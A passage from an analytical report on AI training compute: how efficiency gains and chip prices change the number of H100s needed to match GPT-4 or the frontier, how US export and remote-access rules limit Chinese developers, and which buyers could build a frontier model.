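If Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped releasing weights, people who already had copies could keep using and adapting them. But a better base model would have to come from another developer with thousands of chips.

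## How fast the requirement changes

The computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year, but the computation needed to match the best model on the market has been rising. Chips also get cheaper per unit of computation, which lowers the cost in both cases.

### The three rates

Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The 90% interval is four- to sixfold.

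The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, with an interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a training run that uses five times as many operations as one a year earlier costs 3.4 times as much. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

Chip performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Epoch AI bases this estimate on rated speeds and the purchase price of the chip alone, without the server or network. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, a price no outside buyer could get. Customers who rent chips may see no gain, since H100 rental prices rose during much of 2026.

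The third rate, pre-training efficiency, is the least certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a little under threefold a year. The 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. People often quote a narrower range of about two- to sixfold a year, which is close to the halving time of 5 to 14 months in Epoch AI's summary of an earlier version of the paper.

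### GPT-4's performance in late 2026

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 3.73 years before December 2026. If efficiency had improved threefold a year since then, an equally good model would now take

2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 3^3.73 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is a sixtieth of the original and only slightly more than GPT-3's total. At 40% utilisation, 113 H100s or 45 GB200s could do it in 90 days, and renting the H100s at $2.74 an hour would cost about $670,000. A small change in the annual rate makes a very large difference over nearly four years:

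| Efficiency gain per year | Total gain since GPT-4 | FLOP needed | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.5 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1,500 |
| 2-fold | 13 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 510 |
| 3-fold | 60 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 113 |
| 6-fold | 800 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 9 |
| 10-fold | 5,400 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1 or 2 |

At 64-fold a year, the top of the interval, one H100 could train a GPT-4 in under three hours. That rate clearly hasn't held.

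DeepSeek-V3 is one check on the threefold rate, which predicts that matching GPT-4 would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2024. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than predicted, but V3 was also slightly better than GPT-4. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, it scored 94.1 on a combined measure, close to the 95.5 of GPT-4o, OpenAI's improved successor to GPT-4.

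Other comparisons suggest a much faster fall. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, grouped models by their score on Artificial Analysis's index and tracked the least training compute used to reach each score. In the highest-scoring group whose first model was GPT-4, the requirement fell 8.6-fold a year until July 2025, or about 150-fold in 28 months. At the threefold rate, it would have fallen only 13-fold over that period. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, scored high enough for a group that GPT-4 had not reached.

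But EXAONE 4.0 can't replace GPT-4 in every respect. At about 2 bits per parameter, it can store some 300 megabytes of information, so it must contain far fewer facts than GPT-4. Benchmark scores depend more on reasoning and test-taking skill than on breadth of knowledge, and a developer can tune a small model for the benchmarks.

Real models can also depart from the threefold rate for two other reasons, both of which make the observed compute requirement fall faster. First, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how well models predict text after pre-training, which leaves out reinforcement learning and the other work that produces reasoning models. Second, a model can learn from a stronger one, and its training compute then excludes the compute used for the stronger model.

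Developers' choices can make the compute requirement appear to fall more slowly than it does. A company that expects heavy use trains a small model for much longer than it has to, and few companies stop at GPT-4's level. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the predicted requirement for a GPT-4 equivalent at that date. But it is also more capable than GPT-4, scoring 141 on Epoch AI's capabilities index compared with GPT-4's 126.

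The calculation matters mainly to someone who must train from scratch, since better models than GPT-4 are already free to download.

### Who gets the efficiency gains

Estimates of efficiency come mostly from models that developers had already trained rather than from controlled experiments. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula in which a model's predictions improve with its size, the amount of training text and the date. The formula wrongly assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods. Anson Ho, the lead author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that efficiency could be growing as much as nine times more slowly than estimated.

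Scher's method needs fewer assumptions but relies on only a handful of models at each score. His estimates for different groups range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. Ho's example of what can go wrong is GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold saving repeated every month, the saving over a year would be 240-million-fold.

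A commenter on Scher's post objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had produced the high numbers. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter also made two points that are harder to answer, that developers tune newer models more heavily for benchmarks and that reasoning models replace some training compute with extra compute for each answer.

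*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale. Its main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. If the tenfold rate held back to GPT-4, one H100 could train a model as good as GPT-4 from scratch in under four months. That is half the compute an eight-chip server uses to pre-train an 8-billion-parameter model in a month, and a model of that kind would ordinarily fall far short of GPT-4. Either the rate was lower in the earlier years or much of the gain comes from learning from larger models.

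The threefold rate implies a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. These included the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Together the inventions reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisation raised that factor to about 76, which still left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

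The team then compared the designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives an advantage of 352-fold. Switching to DeepMind's 20 tokens per parameter multiplies the gain by another 3.7. The team could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

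Gundlach and colleagues conclude that efficiency gains have favoured developers with large budgets. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years. But an H100 does 10^16 operations in about 25 seconds. A university with a hundred H100s trains at a scale where the Transformer is already far more efficient than older architectures, so it has also had most of the benefit of better methods.

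The more serious problem for a small buyer is that GPT-4 already had both of the big improvements. A modern mixture of experts seems to gain 63% a year over an LSTM simply because developers keep training larger ones, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold. If that is right, better designs can explain only a small part of the 60-fold saving since GPT-4, and data and post-training would have to account for the rest.

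The evidence for this is thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The team did not test the effect of data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) combined the best-known open training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained models using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate.

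This is better news for small buyers, because anyone can download the improved text. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text without harm. However, many recipe improvements are meant to keep very large runs stable, and an experiment this small would miss their value.

If the compute requirement has fallen only 1.57-fold a year, matching GPT-4's performance would still take about 1,300 H100s for 90 days. A team training from scratch, without learning from a stronger model, can therefore expect to need roughly 100 to 1,300 H100s, plus chips for experiments. The low end applies only if the requirement has fallen threefold a year since GPT-4 and the team knows the best current methods.

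*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Unlike the rates above, this one describes the price of using a model. It includes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, so it can't be converted into a number of training chips.

### How far the frontier has moved

In December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to Lee. Those 23 runs total 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the estimated training computation for Grok 4. GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, in which the site could do about 70 runs of that size.

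Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis to more than double the number of GPT-4-scale training runs possible in a month by the end of 2026. In November, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. By the usual formula, that is enough for about 73 such runs in 30 days at 40% utilisation. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have capacity for more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

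The largest runs have probably not grown as fast as the sites. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 in July 2025 would have brought the largest run to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A 90-day run on 100,000 GB200s at 40% utilisation comes to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a quarter of that. Astra may have used more chips than OpenAI's stated minimum, another company may have trained something larger in secret, or the Grok 4 estimate may be too high. A real slowdown is just as plausible, since OpenAI had already taken the lead with GPT-5, which it trained in a smaller run than its previous model.

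Growth could also slow because the leading companies run out of chips to buy or rent from others. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster by taking a larger share of the total, but Epoch AI notes that once their share is large, their growth depends on how fast the world makes chips. At 2.5-fold a year, a training run's computing power would grow about sixfold in two years instead of 25-fold. Companies can't make up the difference for long by extending runs, which are already close to the length at which waiting for better methods becomes the better choice.

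Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecast how many models would exceed a given amount of training compute as the largest runs grew. It projected the size of the largest run each year, assumed that other models would be spread out below that run roughly as they had been since 2010, and counted those above the threshold. It counted a base model and its post-trained versions as one.

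| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Slow scenario | Median | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| By the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Less than a month before the start of 2027, the public evidence supports a number much smaller than 30. Grok 3, Grok 4 and Astra are very likely above the line, and GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos 5 may be. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models are below it. The Chinese models with published estimates are far below it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24, would have to be ten times larger to reach it.

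That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because Epoch AI's later table of models gives no training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. Google and OpenAI alone released enough of these to change the count considerably. Still, the slow scenario's count of 10 looks closer to the truth than the median forecast's 30. The median forecast was based on the largest training run continuing to grow 4.6-fold a year, and it didn't account for developers getting so much more from post-training.

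### When to redo an estimate

A chip estimate needs a date and a target, as well as the type of chip, the number of days and the utilisation. The target determines how quickly the estimate goes out of date.

| Target | Change in the FLOP needed after a year | When to redo the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a particular run, such as GPT-4's | None | When a new generation of chips arrives |
| Match a fixed level of performance | Falls about threefold, perhaps much more or less | After 8 months |
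| Match the best current model | Rises about fivefold on the long-run trend | After 5 months |

An estimate of the requirement is off by a factor of about two after 8 months if the requirement grows threefold a year, or after 5 months if it grows fivefold. Assuming 40% utilisation and getting 20% produces an equally large error. A budget in dollars goes out of date faster, because chip rental prices can change by a fifth in a month.

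To estimate the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance, it is safer to use published figures for new models that reach it than to keep dividing an older figure by three each year. The published figures show how much compute was enough in practice, and their errors don't compound from year to year.

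## Export rules, chip-count limits and China's developers

Large training runs need thousands of chips, which exporters have to physically ship. The United States has therefore tried to control who trains large models by controlling who gets the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, set out this reasoning in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The European Union bases its threshold on the number of operations used in training. A limit on chips can be converted into a limit on operations, or the reverse, by assuming a length for the training run and a utilisation rate for the chips.

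### Counting chips in TPP

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For an H100 doing dense 16-bit arithmetic, that is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

A chip's 8-bit speed gives the same score as its 16-bit speed, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. A GB200 scores about 40,000 on its 16-bit speed, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s. Both fleets do the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic in a day.

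Dividing TPP by 16 gives the 16-bit speed again, so a 90-day run at 40% utilisation does

(TPP ÷ 16) × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ TPP × 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

The table applies this test to the limits the US government has adopted or drafted since January 2025. A GB300, Nvidia's successor to the GB200, counts as 2.5 H100s.

| Limit | As written | H100s | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, one small buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
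| Diffusion Rule, one country | 790 million TPP | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Draft of early 2026, lower line | 1,000 GB300s | 2,500 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| Draft of early 2026, upper line | 200,000 GB300s | 500,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Remote access, since November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 760 | 2.3 × 10^24 |

These totals assume that the buyer uses every chip for one job.

### The Diffusion Rule and the withdrawn draft

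BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with broad exceptions for close allies. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely barred from receiving them, and most other countries got quotas. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country, which a government could double by giving Washington certain assurances. Small orders had a separate exception, capped at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

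In 90 days, a small buyer could thus have trained a model with more compute than DeepSeek-V3 used, but only a quarter as much as GPT-4 used. Because the allowance was annual, the buyer would have had 3,400 H100s after two years, enough for a GPT-4-scale run in 180 days. A country that put its whole quota into one cluster could have done a GPT-4-scale run in under two weeks and a frontier-scale run in just under ten months. With the doubled quota, the frontier-scale run would have taken about five months.

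BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that data-centre operators authorised by the US government had separate chip allocations, which didn't count towards a country's quota. A country could therefore have more chips than its quota. BIS also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. Otherwise, someone could have avoided the chip limits by obtaining a finished model.

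The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In early 2026 it drafted a replacement with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s, then withdrew the draft in March. The lower threshold would have allowed about a third of a GPT-4-scale training run in 90 days, and the upper one would have allowed three frontier-scale runs. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November.

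### Renting chips abroad

For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent it in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The licence rules did apply to buying chips for a foreign subsidiary. In June 2026, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country need a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

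The rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts renting as well. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau or another embargoed country. The requirement also applies if the operator starts renting to such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

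The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American companies are exempt from this licence requirement if they file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the limit on remote access.

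Twelve million TPP is a low limit for a company that trains large models. In 90 days, 760 H100s could match the pre-training of the largest K2-Horizon model but not that of DeepSeek-V3, which would take them more than four months. This fits the purpose stated in the rule, which Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes: to hinder companies in the embargoed countries from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.)

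### Thresholds in operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (FLOP), regardless of chip type. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A 90-day run at 40% utilisation reaches the European threshold with 3,250 H100s and the American one with 32,500.

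A developer can stay within a chip limit and still use more compute by training for longer. Slowing a run down doesn't avoid a limit on operations, because the run still uses just as many. However, customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips before training begins, while a regulator usually has to rely on the developer to report how many operations a run used. Outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of three or more. An operations threshold is therefore better suited to testing and reporting rules than to a ban.

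Several Chinese models are close to the European threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, 3% below the threshold, so counting the compute for attention or post-training could push the total over. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates about 1.0 × 10^25 for LongCat 2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as for LongCat and estimates about 2.4 × 10^25. That would put K3 well above the European threshold but at about a quarter of the old American one. Some Western commentators already call it a frontier model.

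### Objections to chip limits

**A buyer can train for longer**, but this helps only up to a point. If a run would take more than about nine months, waiting for better methods becomes worthwhile. In nine months, 760 H100s can perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of GPT-4's total, and they would need 53 years to complete a frontier-scale run.

Under the Diffusion Rule, four small buyers could have pooled their annual allowances to import 6,800 H100s, the number needed to complete a GPT-4-scale training run in 90 days. Transfers within a country also needed a licence, so gathering the chips in one building without one would have been illegal, but BIS would have had to find out about it.

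The new rule makes pooling harder by counting together the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rented 760 H100s at each of eight separate sites and trained with a method such as DiLoCo, which needs little communication between sites. With the 1.5-fold efficiency loss Epoch AI cites for eight sites, matching a GPT-4-scale run would take about five months. Exchanging model updates might well make the sites "linked", but the definition is ambiguous, and Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider sending BIS comments on it.

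**Smuggling is the most serious practical problem.** SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of its data. If the figure includes servers and cooling, and the chips were all H100s, that would be roughly a million chips, or 20 times what the Diffusion Rule allowed a whole country. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. The number is one firm's estimate, and the chips are presumably spread over many owners and sites. But a tenth of them in one cluster would be enough for a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

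BIS can respond by tightening controls on the countries that chips pass through, as it has with the five new licence requirements. Stan reports that the US government is also threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. These measures may reduce future smuggling, but chips already in China will keep working for years.

**Better training methods weaken a fixed limit.** If efficiency has improved threefold a year since GPT-4, about 113 H100s can now train an equally good model in 90 days, and the 12-million-TPP limit allows about 760. Even if efficiency has improved only 1.57-fold a year, 760 H100s could do it in about five months. The limit therefore can't stop a buyer from matching GPT-4. It can still keep a buyer from reaching the frontier if the largest training runs keep growing, because leading developers benefit from better methods too.

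An operations threshold has the same weakness. Models below 10^25 FLOP will become more capable each year, so governments must either lower the threshold or accept that it will miss models that would once have been considered dangerous.

**Chip limits burden harmless users.** SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, objected that the Diffusion Rule applied to mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. SIA's members sell chips, so they stood to benefit from fewer restrictions, but the objection is technically sound. TPP measures what a chip could do, and is the same whether the chip trains a model or answers customers' questions. At 340 employees per chip, as in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, 760 H100s could serve about 260,000 office workers.

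Regulators accept some of this burden because they can't easily see what a chip does after export. The small-order exception reduced the burden in 2025, and the exemption for recommendation systems reduces it now. It is still considerable. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule.

### Nvidia chips in China

Chinese developers can also buy some American chips legally. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US government considers licences for exports to China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 TPP and has a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for this review. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory, so about 6,800 of them could also complete a GPT-4-scale run in 90 days. The GB200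 does not qualify because it scores about 40,000 TPP, nearly twice the limit.

Exporters have to certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received. Those rules could still allow large exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This scenario was a warning about what the policy might allow, not an estimate of Nvidia's actual sales.

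Licensed H200s are particularly useful for training because Chinese alternatives are harder to program. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

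### Training on Chinese chips

The largest documented training run on Chinese chips is probably LongCat 2.0's. Meituan said it trained the model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (about 48 billion active), on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. It did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. That rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests it was the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Assuming 30% utilisation and allowing for failures and restarts, Cunningham estimates the run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on the whole cluster.

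At 40% utilisation, H100s would need about 290,000 chip-days for the same number of operations, so one H100 would have replaced nearly six of Meituan's chips. This ratio is rough because Meituan has not published the run's length or utilisation. The run shows that Chinese hardware can complete pre-training at half of GPT-4's scale, which was recently in doubt.

Huawei's data-centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of the largest clusters now available. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on its buildings, which indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. They assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were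 in operation, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre in the world, or closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the figure Epoch AI gave elsewhere that month. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

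At 40% utilisation, the whole campus could do 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, half the compute of a frontier-scale run. Huawei chips may not reach 40%. At Cunningham's figure of 30%, and with 25% to 60% of the time lost to failures and delays, the total falls to between 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Huawei also has other customers at the site, so any one developer is unlikely to get the whole campus for three months.

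Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. It estimates that the computing equipment currently draws 170 megawatts. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about three times what a GB200 rack needs for the same computing power. China has plenty of electricity, so the inefficiency raises costs but probably doesn't prevent large clusters.

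The supply of chips is a tighter constraint. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, but its customers use them for every kind of AI work. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Much of the gap comes from Huawei's lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. In September, Huawei postponed the worldwide launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand at home, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

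Among other Chinese chipmakers, Cambricon shipped about 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and Moore Threads has a 10,000-chip cluster. Even on the generous assumption that each Moore Threads chip is as fast as an H100, that cluster would perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, enough for about one and a half GPT-4-scale runs. Developers can't readily combine chips from several makers in one training run because their software, networks and number formats differ. They can use the smaller fleets for experiments and inference, which leaves the large Huawei clusters free for pre-training.

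The number of Huawei chips needed to replace one Nvidia chip depends on the task. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in a leaked conversation that the company's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, where memory speed matters most, but puts it at eight or ten to one for training. On his figures, completing a training run the size of Kimi K3's in 90 days takes about 27,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs, compared with 7,800 Nvidia H100s by the usual formula.

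The November rule may push Chinese developers to do more training at home. SemiAnalysis thinks they may train in China and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Under the new limit, running models abroad would be easier than training them there, because a service can spread its users over many small, unconnected data centres, while a large training run needs a single cluster or fast links between sites.

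### How Chinese developers stay close to the frontier

Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed models, which is surprisingly little given the difference in computing power. If GPT-6 Astra trained for 90 days on 100,000 GB200s at 40% utilisation, it used more than 30 times as much compute as Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3. If efficiency triples each year, it would take over three years to reduce the compute needed by that much.

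Most competing American models are much smaller than the largest run, which is probably part of the answer. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, about four times the estimate for K3. Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year once post-training is included. At that rate, a fourfold difference equals about seven months of progress. At threefold a year it equals 15 months, so this explanation works only if progress has been fast.

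Chinese developers also design their models to need less arithmetic. Kimi K3 and LongCat are mixtures of experts, and LongCat stores common token patterns in a 135-billion-parameter table, which replaces some calculation with memory. American laboratories can use mixtures of experts too, so these designs give an advantage only over competitors with less efficient designs.

Learning from American models, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing with Claude, probably helps Chinese developers too. Benchmark scores may also overstate how close they are to the leaders.

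The chip shortage may hurt developers more before and after the final training run than during it. MiniMax and Z.ai spent 23 to 35 times less on research compute than OpenAI, a far larger difference than the fourfold one above. Chips that are serving users are also unavailable for experiments. Cunningham estimates that developing a model like K3 in a mostly domestic programme would take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. He concludes that export controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they build models rather than whether they can.

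That seems right for models of K3's size but is less certain for larger ones. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). On Cunningham's assumptions, these chips could do about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than any Chinese training run with a published estimate. A frontier-scale run would take the same cluster more than ten months.

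## Which buyers can build a frontier model

Announcements of chip purchases usually give one number, the total. To judge whether the buyer could train a large model, it helps to ask seven questions, in this order:

1. How many chips can the buyer put on one job? A GPT-4-scale run takes about 6,800 H100s for 90 days. A frontier-scale run takes 163,000 H100s or 64,000 GB200s.
2. Does a fast network connect them? Chips in separate cities need fibre like Meta's, or a method such as DiLoCo that nobody has yet shown to work at frontier scale.
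3. For how many months can the buyer have them exclusively? Three is normal, and beyond about nine it is better to start later with newer methods.
4. How much chip time is left for research? Final runs took only 10–23% of research compute spending at the three companies with published estimates.
5. Can the buyer pay for the whole programme and power it? At frontier scale that means roughly $5.5 billion to $13 billion and 128 megawatts.
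6. Can the buyer legally get the chips? Most buyers outside China can, though some countries now need a licence for each shipment.
7. Does the buyer have people who have done this before, and trillions of tokens of good text?

Most buyers fail on the first question. Many of the rest fail on the third, because they have already promised their chips to customers or other projects. Staff and data come last only because a buyer with everything else can usually hire the staff and license the data.

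The table shows how much training different numbers of H100s can do in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | A real model near this size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 × 10^22 | The smallest K2-Horizon model (2.7 × 10^22) |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3 (3.15 × 10^23) |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | GPT-4.5 (estimated at 1.2–5.6 × 10^26) |

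Each of these models would fit in the memory of the cluster listed beside it, and a team with newer data and methods should be able to train a better model on the same chips.

### Universities and small firms

Most universities belong in the first two rows. Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024, which was large by academic standards. One team using all 300 for 90 days could do about 9 × 10^23 operations, three times the total used to train GPT-3. But many research groups share a university cluster, and few can have all of it for even a week.

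The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which Abu Dhabi funds, is the main exception. Pre-training its largest K2-Horizon model took as much arithmetic as about 700 H100s can do in 90 days, so that run is close to the third row.

A company can train a modest model from scratch for much less. Engineering Group, an Italian IT company, did so in 2026. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, describe a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. About a quarter of the text was Italian. The team used up to 512 A100s and reported the chip time for every stage:

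| Stage | A100-hours | Duration | Average utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 23 days | 21% |
| Longer passages | 2,000 | 20 hours | 14% |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 7 days | 8% |
| Post-training | 4,000 | 10 days | Well below 10% |

The total is about 250,000 hours, so chip time alone would cost €500,000 at the team's assumed price of €2 an hour. From the hours and utilisation, the team calculated 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, reasonably close to the 4.5 × 10^22 that the 6ND rule gives for pre-training. GPT-4 took nearly 400 times as much compute.

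On H100s at 40% utilisation, the same operations would take only 40,000 chip-hours, or $110,000 at October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour. The difference comes from older chips and low utilisation.

According to Ciarfaglia and colleagues, the model performs about as well on common benchmarks as dense models of 8 to 16 billion parameters trained on six to ten times as much text. Half a million euros is a reasonable price for a company that wants a small Italian-speaking model and full control of the training data. But nothing about the project suggests that the company could build a frontier model, which would need thousands of times as much compute.

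### National programmes

Governments have far more chips than this, but usually split them among many users. The table shows what some national and European machines could do if one team ran all the listed chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. It uses the speed of a GB200 for chips that don't exist yet.

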